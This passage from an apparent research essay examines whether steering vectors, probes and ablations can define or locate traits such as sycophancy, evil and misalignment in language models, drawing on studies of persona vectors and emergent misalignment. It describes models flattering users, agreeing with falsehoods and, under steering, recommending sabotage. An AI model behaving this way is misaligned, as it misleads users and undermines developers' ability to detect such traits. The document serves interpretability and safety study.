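The two studies also use "sycophancy" for different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues use it to mean agreeing with a claim the model can tell is false. Most of Buchan's sycophancy topics are matters of taste, where neither side is false. Even a vector that perfectly captured one kind of sycophancy might not capture the other.

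Accidental differences between the groups can enter a vector in the same way. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all the model's mistakes are on questions with the same correct answer, subtracting its failures from its successes also subtracts one answer from the other. The vector may then push the model towards a particular answer without improving its reasoning.

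Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found this problem with ethical theories, which are closer to values. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made each theory's vectors by contrasting an instruction to apply the theory with a neutral request for a decision and reasons. They then used the vectors to steer three open models answering moral dilemmas, and a judge scored how far each answer applied each theory, from 0 to 1.

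Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, moving them apart by a total of 0.75 to 1. But the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had almost the same effect. In the main experiment, they differed on average by reliably less than 1/12, the smallest gain Xu and Sun had decided in advance to count as useful. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word.

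Xu and Sun trace this to the contrast. Both instructions ask for an ethical theory and the neutral one doesn't, so both vectors mainly contain a request to apply some theory. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the share of their squared length that they don't have in common is

(1 − c) / 2

Xu and Sun put this share at 5% to 8%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90. The method doesn't always fail, since it produced distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common.

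A high reading on the Kantian vector might therefore show only that a model is reasoning about ethics in some way. The study's limits include small models and only 32 test situations for its main comparison. Its two judges also agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores, but the identical answers don't depend on any judge.

### The same answer for different reasons

In the earlier example, three imaginary models praised a flawed business plan, one to win approval, one out of kindness and one to earn a reward. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for similar differences in motive in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and used system prompts to create three personas. One agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They compared these with a neutral prompt.

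In 57.8% of cases, a judge that read only the answers correctly identified which of five conditions had produced them. Linear probes on the activations made no errors from layer 14 onwards. This looks like strong support for an inner definition, because the activations separate motives that are hard to tell apart in the text. The probes may have been detecting the different system prompts, so Jain and colleagues removed the personas and used only the situation to create each kind of pressure. A probe still identified the kind of pressure with 96.7% accuracy.

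The situations were worded differently, though, so a probe could also have learned their wording. Jain and colleagues accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text. They say they use the names of the motives for convenience, and don't claim that the model feels warmth or fear.

With the neutral prompt, the model's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding persona about 85% of the time, but its answers most often resembled those of the approval-seeking persona (54%). The label "conflict-avoiding" comes from a persona that Jain and colleagues wrote, so the match in activations shows that the model's ordinary activations resemble the ones it has when told to play that persona. This doesn't establish that the model wants to avoid conflict and only sounds ingratiating, which would be the conclusion if activations defined the motive.

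Jain and colleagues also found that all three kinds of sycophancy share a dominant direction, which a single sycophancy vector would mostly capture. Sycophancy is therefore only partly like jade, a single name for two different minerals. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), an earlier and preliminary comparison, found that the sycophancy vector in some small models was closest to a vector for extraversion.

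Human judgements of sycophancy also combine several traits. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots. Their ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Sycophancy was also consistently linked to empathy. Replacing a language-model judge with human raters would therefore not give researchers a label for a single trait, and a vector built from these ratings might well pick up warmth.

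### A new word for the evil vector

An informal experiment posted online in 2026 found evidence of such mixtures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters built an evil vector with the usual persona-vector procedure, and it seemed to work. When they steered the model with it, a judge gave the model's answers an average evil score of 92.9 out of 100.

They then taught the model a new word for what the vector does, using a technique called neologism learning, which is described in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The technique freezes the model and trains only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the input. Here the training examples were answers the model had written while steered towards evil, along with normal answers for contrast, so the word should come to stand for whatever distinguishes the steered answers. The experimenters could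 then ask the model what the word meant, without steering it.

The model described the word for the evil vector mostly as something like existential dread, with evil a minor part of its meaning. When the experimenters instead trained a word on answers to prompts that asked for evil, the word did mean evil, so the shift toward dread seems to come from the steered answers. The word for the sycophancy vector mainly meant warmth.

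A model's account of a word it has just learned isn't very reliable, so the experimenters also tested the idea with prompts. When they told the model to be dreadful but not evil, its answers projected about as far onto the evil vector as the steered answers did, but their average evil score was only 18.7. Asked for advice on becoming powerful, it wrote gloomily about the emptiness of power. When they told it to be warm but not sycophantic, its answers also projected strongly onto the sycophancy vector, while the judge's sycophancy score fell from 89.1 to 55.4. That is still fairly high, so either warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy or the judge treats some warmth as sycophantic.

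The experimenters conclude that the evil vector is better understood as a dread vector that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely. Their results don't support a claim this strong, because a prompt for "evil but not dreadful" also produced high projections, only slightly lower than those for dread.

 

A vector that mixes evil and dread fits the evidence better. Suppose the first coordinate stood for evil and the second for dread, and the vector was (3, 4), with length 5. An activation of (5, 0), which represents only evil, projects to 15/5 = 3, and one of (0, 5), which represents only dread, projects to 20/5 = 4. We therefore couldn't tell from a high projection which trait was present.

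Even this conclusion is tentative, because the experiment used one small model and another language model scored the answers for evil. Small differences between the projections of the dreadful and evil answers also mean little, since a single detailed prompt produced the dreadful answers and five vaguer prompts produced the evil answers used to build the vector.

One commenter on the post argued that the original training answers sounded like someone play-acting a film villain, whereas people who do evil usually talk much like anyone else. If so, the vector may have accurately captured examples that were a poor guide to malice. Another commenter thought the main lessons were how much unrelated content steering vectors carry and how hard it is to train a word that the model will describe faithfully. The same commenter also asked how unusual the answers were in all the dimensions that a single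 projection ignores. Another comment cited an earlier finding, from the study of emotion directions by Sofroniew and colleagues, that steering towards "loving" increased sycophancy.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives some support to the worry about examples. It sorted the answers behind its own evil vectors by Baumeister's four roots of evil. Few of the answers showed idealism (doing harm for a moral cause) or threatened egotism (attacking someone who has challenged you). The researchers think their prompts partly explain this. A vector built from such answers might miss a model willing to hurt people for an ideal, which is one of the kinds of malice developers would most want to detect.

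Vectors with other names can also change these traits. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from pairs of prompts, one stating that a program would grade the answer and the other that a person would. Steering with it changed how often the model acted violently and told falsehoods, though the researchers are not sure how to interpret this. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for roles such as "skeptic" could change sycophancy about as much as a standard sycophancy vector, although their cosine similarity with it was below 0.17. The same name may also mean different things in different models. Zeng and colleagues report that some behaviours that act as ordinary persona directions in one model work more like safety policies in another.

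### What a definition would have to say

If we defined evil in Qwen2.5-7B as a high projection onto its evil vector, the dreadful answers would be about as evil as the steered ones, and the judge's score of 18.7 for them would be wrong. Similarly, if Buchan's vector defined sycophancy, making a model less likely to say that the Earth is round would make it less sycophantic.

Someone could accept these verdicts and use "evil" as a technical term for the projection, but developers would still need to find out whether an "evil" model is likely to hurt anyone.

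More plausibly, these vectors are not the true directions for evil and sycophancy. But anyone who says this is judging them by a standard other than the vectors themselves. The experimenters used a judge's reading of the answers, and Buchan used whether the model agreed with true statements. If the vectors defined the traits, neither result could have counted against them.

Behavioural measures also produced errors in these experiments. Measuring agreement with only one side of a question made a preference for books look like sycophancy. Buchan corrected this by asking about the other side too, which is also a behavioural test, so a behavioural definition can allow for it.

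### Whether better methods would repair the label

These problems may only show that the vectors were badly made. Vennemeyer and colleagues improved on a general sycophancy vector by choosing the contrast more carefully, and others might do the same for malice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests three repairs for its own case: balancing the successes and failures across the possible answers, removing the part of the vector that directly favours particular output words, and swapping the labels in the examples so that a label is no longer tied to one answer.

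Comparing answers that are equally full of dread but differ in malice would probably improve the evil vector. But researchers can balance only the differences they have thought of, and nobody would have balanced dread before suspecting that it mattered. Some traits also lack a suitable comparison. Buchan notes that testing both sides works only if the unwanted behaviour has an appropriate counterpart, such as agreement with truths for agreement with falsehoods.

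A better contrast may also produce a direction with only a weak effect. Xu and Sun tested the direction that separates the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, which removes their shared part. At its normal length, this direction produced about a tenth as much separation as prompting, no more than a random direction of the same length as the original vectors. Larger doses produced between a quarter and four tenths as much before the quality of the answers fell too far. The models can clearly distinguish the theories, since they respond to the prompts, but one direction at one layer doesn't seem to give access to that ability.

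Even with a careful contrast, the resulting direction depends on the examples used. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions from arithmetic with directions from general factual claims in Llama-3.3-70B. The cosine similarity was 0.68 at the last token of the response and −0.12 two tokens earlier. The value of 0.68 suggests that the two sets of examples share something real, but researchers who equate the trait with a particular direction would still have to say which of the two it is.

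Researchers could also replace the single direction with a subspace. Jain and colleagues found eight directions for each motive and added the model's average shift along them to its activations under a neutral prompt. This reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. A subspace can represent a trait with several components, but it may also include more that is unrelated to the trait. Researchers would also need a rule for which combinations of readings count as sycophancy, and that rule would have to come from outside the subspace.

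Researchers don't have to choose a contrast to find sparse-autoencoder features, but they still have to label them, and they could easily give the wrong name to a feature that responds to both dread and evil.

Buchan suggests looking at attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. A few heads might distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement, and the distinction might be diluted when the residual stream adds their outputs together. If so, steering those heads should reduce one kind of agreement without the other. If the difference arises only as the model writes its answer, steering heads at a single layer should fail as well. Nobody has yet settled which explanation is right in Buchan's case.

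Suppose one of these repairs worked, and researchers found a direction whose activation rose with malice and stayed low for dread, villainous acting and everything else they tried. They would have good reason to trust it, perhaps even over a judge's opinion of a doubtful answer, just as Shea describes using chemistry to correct the ordinary test for water. But their trust would depend on tests that didn't assume the direction was right, and a new failure of the same kind would be a reason to revise it.

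Research on model internals has so far mostly split sycophancy into separate behaviours, such as flattering people and agreeing with their false claims. This is useful to developers, because training a model not to flatter people may leave it just as willing to agree that 18 − 12 is 5. Developers still have to decide which of these behaviours they mean by "sycophantic", because the activations can't be used to determine that.

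## What steering shows about where a trait is located

Suppose researchers did find a malice vector that responded to malice and to nothing else they tried. They would still want to know whether the model uses it, and the usual test is steering. If adding the vector makes the model malicious, it is tempting to conclude that they have found where the malice is. The argument would be:

1. Adding v to the activations makes the model show the trait.
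2. Therefore, the trait is located in v.

The experiment shows only that adding a vector of that length, at that layer and on those prompts, is enough to produce the trait. People can move a car by pushing on its rear bumper, but the bumper isn't what normally moves it. To conclude that the trait is located in v, we need three more premises: that the model uses v when nobody is steering it, that v affects this trait and little else, and that no other direction would work as well.

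The premise about specificity often fails. For example, Buchan's sycophancy vector made a model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. The other two premises could fail even if a vector's label were exactly right.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even the claim that steering is sufficient to produce a behaviour is usually based on an average across test questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examines individual questions instead. For each dataset and each style of prompt, the researchers built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the answer that showed the behaviour and the answer that didn't.

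Every style of prompt produced vectors that widened this gap on average, but between 29% and 43% of the test samples moved the wrong way. In the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half of the samples moved the wrong way, and some vectors gave a worse average than no steering.

The average effect of steering can hide answers that move in the wrong direction. If 65 out of 100 answers move by 2 in the intended direction and 35 move by 1 in the other, the average change is still 0.95 in the intended direction. Yet adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely on those 35 questions, which would be strange if the trait simply were that direction.

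Steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others. It worked best when the difference in activations between showing the behaviour and not showing it pointed in a similar direction across training examples. So some behaviours may have a fairly consistent direction, while for others the vector is an average of differences that have little in common.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same problem, suggests several explanations. Different inputs may need pushes of different strengths, or the model may arrange its activations differently for unfamiliar topics. The push may also take the activations outside the range the later layers learned to process. These are hypotheses, but other researchers have direct evidence for the last one.

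### Pushes outside the normal range

Real text produces activations in only a small region of the activation space, and that region may be curved. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so the activation can leave that region along the way even when it starts and ends there.

For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and an activation halfway along the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. The later layers then process an activation that doesn't correspond to any day.

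*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" The researchers compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations. Steering along the curve produced outputs more like those the model gives without intervention.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem with numbers. The researchers started with a model whose predictions were centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 100, and tried to move the centre to 500 by steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700. When the centre reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve moved the centre and kept the spread about the same. A researcher who checked only the centre would have missed that the straight-line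 vector also changed how uncertain the model was.

These experiments concern days and numbers, and models may represent traits differently. The objection also applies less to small amounts of steering, like the small shifts along the preference vector that changed Gemma's choices. But a persona vector that works only at high strength might produce the trait through a process that never occurs in the model without steering.

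*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering with a difference of means almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so we could in principle list them all, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. If we add a vector to one of these points, the chance of landing exactly on another is zero.

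Mishra and colleagues also tested an evil persona vector on three small models. They used a search procedure that can work out a prompt from the activations it produces. The procedure recovered the original prompts from normal activations but found no prompt that matched the steered ones. The closest prompt was usually the original, which produced an ordinary answer without steering. In one example, the closest prompt was the original question about getting ahead at work. The model recommended sabotage when steered and gave advice about goals and skills when not steered.

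This result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. An activation that differs from a normal one by a millionth is almost certainly unreachable, although the model would treat the two alike. Mishra and colleagues leave close matches to future work. They compare steering to a brain–computer interface that moves a muscle by stimulating it from outside. This is a fair warning, since the movement would be real but wouldn't show how the person normally moves. However, the theorem doesn't establish that evil-steered activations are abnormal in a way that matters.

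### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath raise a mathematical objection to the premise that no other direction steers as well. If adding a vector v₀ has no effect on the later layers, then v and v + v₀ steer the model in the same way, at least when the steering is weak.

The matrix J in that argument is the Jacobian. It has one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that word's score changes as that number changes. The vectors that J maps to zero make up its null space, written ker J.

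The vectors that steer in the same way as v form the class v + ker J. Its size depends on the rank of J, which is the number of independent ways the scores can change. If activations have d dimensions and J has rank r, the null space ker J has d − r dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath put r at 57 out of 4,096 for a Llama model and 139 out of 2,048 for a Qwen model. For every dimension that affects the scores, there would then be about 71 that don't in Llama, and about 14 in Qwen.

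### The same push with opposite readings

Three dimensions are enough to see why this matters. Suppose a model has only two outputs, and they depend on the first two coordinates of the activation but not the third:

J = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

Take v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 2). Then Jv and Jv′ are both (1, 0), so the two vectors steer alike. Now use them to read the activation h = (0.2, 0.5, −1):

h · v = 0.2

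h · v′ = 0.2 − 2 = −1.8

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives projections of 0.2 and −0.80. This activation would be slightly sycophantic if v were the sycophancy direction, but well towards the opposite end if v′ were. The dot product of h with a member (1, 0, β) of the class is 0.2 − β, which can be any number, depending on β.

The vectors can also rank two activations differently on the trait. A second activation, (0.1, 0.5, 1), has a dot product of 0.1 with v and 2.1 with v′. The first activation is more sycophantic than the second when measured with v, but less sycophantic when measured with v′.

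A difference of means could easily produce v′. If the third coordinate tends to be higher in sycophantic responses, the difference would include it even though the model never uses it, and the resulting vector would steer just as well as v.

### Whether the tests support the argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on five traits in two models by adding random perpendicular directions to each steering vector. This mostly changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations, though the differences reached about 0.7 in some of their further tests. Even the small differences are hard to interpret.

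Showing that v and a changed version of v steer equally well requires showing that v steers at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath's tables don't show this, because they don't compare trait scores under v with scores under no steering. If v had no effect, adding a random vector to it could leave the scores unchanged because neither vector affects the trait.

An earlier version of their paper, which covered formality, politeness and humour, makes this worry more serious. It reports scores for ten random perpendicular vectors per trait, used without v. Their scores were between 96% and 101% of v's. A random vector should not make a model as polite as a politeness vector does, so most likely neither changed the scores much. The scoring was also crude, because it mainly counted words that mark a text as formal, polite or humorous.

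That version also set a second condition for equivalence, that prompts with high scores under one vector should have high scores under the other. The results didn't meet this condition, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.41. Random variation in the generated text could partly explain the low correlations, but they give no support to the claim.

The length of the added vector matters too. In the five-trait tests the random vector had length 1, while v kept whatever length the extraction gave it. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and it would be no surprise that the result steered much as before. In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the added vector, w, so that the sum was about as long as v. For perpendicular vectors,

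‖v + w‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²

so w has to be short. To keep the sum within 1% of the length of v, w could be at most 14% as long as v.

When they did use a random vector as long as v, it moved the next-word scores between 54% and 105% as far as v did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that nearly all directions are invisible. If 139 of Qwen's dimensions affected the scores equally and the other 1,909 had no effect, a typical random vector would have only √(139/2048), or 26%, of the effect of an equally long vector lying entirely within those 139. For Llama the figure would be 12%. The steering vectors may themselves have been mostly invisible, or the null spaces may be smaller than Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate.

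They explain the stable trait scores by comparing the effect of v to a strong, steady northward wind and the effect of the random vector to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but doesn't push consistently in any direction. This is plausible, but it doesn't depend on a null space. Suppose a model responds to all three coordinates, and its formality depends only on the first. Adding (0, 0, 2) to a formality vector would then change the model's outputs without changing their formality. The original and modified vectors would get the same formality score, but readers could tell them apart by other features of the output.

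### Whether there is a null space at all

The Jacobian's shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a typical vocabulary as about 50,000 words and a typical activation as about 4,000 numbers. A matrix with 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns can have rank 4,000, in which case only the zero vector has no effect. They acknowledge this, but argue that in practice the rank is much lower because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways.

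Work on a related matrix suggests that full rank is possible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) averaged Jacobians over a thousand prompts to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a word's direction makes the model more disposed to say that word, now or later. They note that these directions outnumber the dimensions of the space, so the directions may together span it. If they do, every push changes the score of some word, at least on average.

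Venkatesh and Kurapath's best reply is to count only directions with a large enough effect. Their "effective rank" leaves out directions whose effect is below a small fraction of the largest, such as one ten-thousandth. With that cutoff, a push along an excluded direction would have to be more than 10,000 times as long to match a push along the strongest one, so researchers could ignore it for most purposes. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this some support. In models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the researchers could approximate the whole computation for a single input using only a few directions. But those directions apply to the input embeddings, while persona vectors usually apply to middle layers.

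It is also unclear how Venkatesh and Kurapath's rank estimates relate to the Jacobian. They based the estimates on how the activations vary, and acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones the model ignores. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for averaged Jacobians, how much the activations vary along a direction can be completely unrelated to that direction's average effect on the output. In its example, the activations vary along two directions, but only the first has an average effect on the output. If the variance is β along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first accounts for β/(1 + β) of the total, which can be as close to 0 or 1 as we like without changing the averaged Jacobian.

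### One null space or many

J also depends on the prompt, because the later layers respond differently in different contexts. The vectors v and v + v₀ are equivalent in general only if v₀ is in the null space of J for every prompt.

In the three-dimensional example, the third coordinate had no effect on the model's output. Suppose that is true on one prompt, but on another the second coordinate has no effect instead. Then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have the same effect on the first prompt but different effects on the second, so a researcher could tell them apart by trying both prompts. Each prompt has its own null space, but every nonzero vector affects the output on at least one of the two prompts.

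Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts won't help, because the model's weights determine which directions don't affect its output. They illustrate this with prompts that all respond to the same 139 dimensions of Qwen's activations. Their conclusion follows if all prompts are like this, but the illustration assumes that they are instead of showing it.

Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians for four open models on 96 prompts, including encyclopedia articles in six languages, code, poems and recipes. They measured how the middle layer affects the last layer one token ahead, at eight positions in each prompt. The average of the 768 matrices looked quite different from the individual ones. The researchers compared only the hundred strongest directions, so they didn't measure the null spaces, but their results make it harder to assume that one matrix can represent all prompts.

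Averaging can even make an important direction appear to have no effect. In another part of their example, a direction pushes the output one way in half of the contexts and equally far the other way in the rest, so its average effect is zero even though it changes the output every time. A trait direction could behave like this if, say, the same steering made a model agree with one user and contradict another.

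If null spaces differ enough between prompts, testing on many prompts could rule out most of the alternatives to v, which would partly restore the premise that only one direction works. But the same variation would make the effect of v depend on the prompt, making it less plausible that the trait is located in one fixed vector.

### Directions for reading and for writing

Two vectors can have the same effect when used for steering but give different results when used for measurement, even without an exact null space. Suppose a model represents sycophancy by adding (1, 0) to its activation and warmth by adding (1, 1). An activation containing only warmth and one containing only sycophancy both have a dot product of 1 with the sycophancy vector. Detecting sycophancy by itself requires a different vector, (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with sycophancy and 0 with warmth.

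But this vector would be a poor choice for steering, because

(1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1)

Adding this direction would make the model more sycophantic and also colder. This may be one reason the linear probes tested by Wu and colleagues detected concepts as well as differences of means did, but steered less than half as well. Gurnee and colleagues account for this difference between detecting and steering when they swap one concept for another, using one set of vectors to measure how much of each concept is present and another to write the new amounts.

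They also tested how much of an extracted vector is responsible for its effect. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered a request to talk about some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 of the word directions described above and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

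The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice. They scaled the two parts to the same size so that size alone could not explain a difference in their effects. The new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the first part and 5% with the second. The second part, which was larger before scaling, was therefore related to the concept but had little influence on what Claude reported. This is better evidence for Venkatesh and Kurapath's practical point than their own tests, though it concerns concepts rather than traits, and the larger part may matter for other behaviour. A projection onto the full vector could mostly reflect the part that had little effect on the answer.

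Even the 5% was indirect. The effect of the second part fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant word directions at their normal levels throughout the run. Pushing along the second part had worked only by causing later layers to write the concept along the word directions. A persona vector could work the same way, by setting off a process that produces the trait elsewhere in the model.

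The location of a trait also changes from layer to layer. Ostrow and colleagues decompose a Jacobian into pairs of directions. A push along the first direction in a pair at an earlier layer produces a change along the second at the last layer. If both directions help the model produce flattery, flattery may not be located in any single direction.

### Identifying a trait with a class of directions

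Identifying sycophancy with the whole class of vectors that steer alike, v + ker J, works for steering, because any member of the class will do, but not for defining the trait by projection. A definition by projection has to assign each activation a single number, and different members of the class give different numbers for the same activation.

We could fix this by always using the shortest member of the class, which has no component in the null space. In the three-dimensional example, that is (1, 0, 0), which gives the activation h a reading of 0.2. This is a sensible choice, since activity that has no effect on the later layers can't contribute to flattery. However, the reading then depends only on the part of the activation that can affect the model's outputs, which brings the definition closer to a disposition to respond in certain ways.

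It also makes the direction depend on the prompt. Suppose researchers extract (1, 0, 2). On a prompt where the third coordinate has no effect on the model's output, the shortest equivalent vector is (1, 0, 0), and the activation h has a projection of 0.2 onto it. On a prompt where the second coordinate has no effect, the shortest equivalent vector is (1, 0, 2), and the same activation has a projection of −0.80. The definition would have to include a rule for finding the direction on each prompt, and that rule would largely determine which values the definition attributes to the model.

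Venkatesh and Kurapath propose to single out one vector with further assumptions. If traits vary independently of one another and have suitable statistical distributions, independent component analysis can recover their directions. If the true vector has only a few nonzero entries, researchers can search for the sparsest vector that has the right effect. They can also look for a direction that remains stable across prompts or layers while accidental associations change.

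These methods give the right answer only if their assumptions are true of the model. Independence is doubtful for sycophancy, which people's ratings consistently link to empathy. Stability is easier to check, because researchers can test a vector on new prompts. Many current vectors would probably fail this test, because steering often moves answers the wrong way.

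## What ablation shows about where a trait is located

Steering can produce a trait through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Ablation seems to avoid this problem because it only removes something. If removing the part of a model's activations along v stops the model from being malicious, the model was relying on that part in some way. It is then easy to conclude that the malice was in v.

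Concluding that a trait is located in a direction because ablating the direction removes the trait confuses four properties. A direction is necessary for a trait if the trait never occurs without it, and sufficient if adding it produces the trait. It is specific if removing it changes that trait and little else. It is complete if it accounts for the whole trait in every situation where the model shows it. A successful ablation is evidence that the direction is necessary on the prompts the researchers tried, but doesn't establish the other three properties.

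### Two misleading results

Suppose a model flatters the user whenever either of two quantities, a and b, is greater than 1, and both are 2. If we remove a, b is still 2 and the model still flatters, and the same happens if we remove b. Each result makes the removed component look irrelevant, although either alone is enough to produce flattery. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination, and argues that interventions on a model's components will systematically miss such causes. Overdetermination may explain why Gemma's choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, although steering with it could almost determine them. The other directions they found that predicted preferences may have been enough to keep the choices the same.

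Now suppose that flattery requires both a and c to be above 1, where a tracks the user's wish for praise and c carries general fluency. Removing either one ends the flattery, so both are necessary. But removing c also leaves the model unable to write a proper sentence. To tell a from c, researchers have to check what else the model loses when each is removed.

Research on misaligned models usually scores an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, so an ablation that turned malicious answers into gibberish would bring the score down to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that this score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. It therefore also reports capability, coherence and refusals, and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one.

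### How later layers compensate

Removing a component also changes the input to everything after it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated one attention layer and found that another compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with damage.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four open models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Many later components constantly opposed the core. When the researchers weakened the core's signal, this opposition weakened too. They argue that nothing is being repaired, although the weaker opposition looks like compensation.

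For example, suppose a component adds 4 to the score for an answer, and a later component subtracts a quarter of what the first one adds. The score is then 4 − 1 = 3. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 3, to 0, even though that component had added 4.

Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution, E, changes roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the later component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is negative if that component opposes the core. In the example, own is 0 and γ is −1. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. But the models only had to answer "true" or "false", and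 traits usually show in longer answers.

The same analysis suggests that ablation is closer to steering than it looks. Setting a projection to zero is not the same as making it neutral. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average projection was 3.48 with the trait and 0.32 without it, so the midpoint was 1.90 and each average was 1.58 away from it. On the scale above, where the average with the trait is at 1 and the average without it at −1, ablation puts a response at

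(0 − 1.90) / 1.58 = −1.20

This is slightly past the average without the trait. If the two averages had been 8 and 5, ablation would have put the response at −4.33, far outside the normal range. The later layers would then receive an activation unlike their usual inputs, as they do under strong steering.

### Several dimensions and several layers

A trait can also survive ablation of a single direction because it takes up more than one dimension. Suppose a model's malicious answers have the activation (2, 0) on medical questions and (0, 2) on questions about money, and the model answers maliciously whenever either number is above 0.5. If harmless answers average (0, 0) and the two topics are equally common, the difference of means is (1, 1). Ablating that direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1). One number is still 1 in each case, so the model still answers maliciously.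 Researchers would have to remove both dimensions to prevent this.

The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Ablating a direction from the residual stream at one layer tests whether the trait depends on the direction at that point, but later layers can write the direction back using information stored elsewhere. Ablating it at every layer prevents this, and so tests whether the model can show the trait without the direction at all. However, this also removes the direction wherever the model uses it for something else, so the effect is less likely to be specific to the trait.

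### Models that become malicious after narrow training

The most extensive ablation evidence on a broad trait comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that further training on insecure code made a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on bad medical or financial advice can have the same effect. In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, and a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how free it is of harmful aims) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

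Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction could control whether a model refuses requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Soligo and colleagues looked for a similar direction for misalignment. They took the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Steering with this direction made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

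Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

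Steering away from a feature differs from ablating it because subtracting enough of the feature can push its activation past zero, which might suppress malice even if the feature had no part in producing it. These results therefore show that the feature can control misalignment, but not that misalignment depends on it. The ten features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

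Soligo and colleagues argued that models trained on different data converge on the same direction, because the cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this convergence depends on the data. In Olmo, an open model, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, just rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a cosine of only 0.46 to the original.

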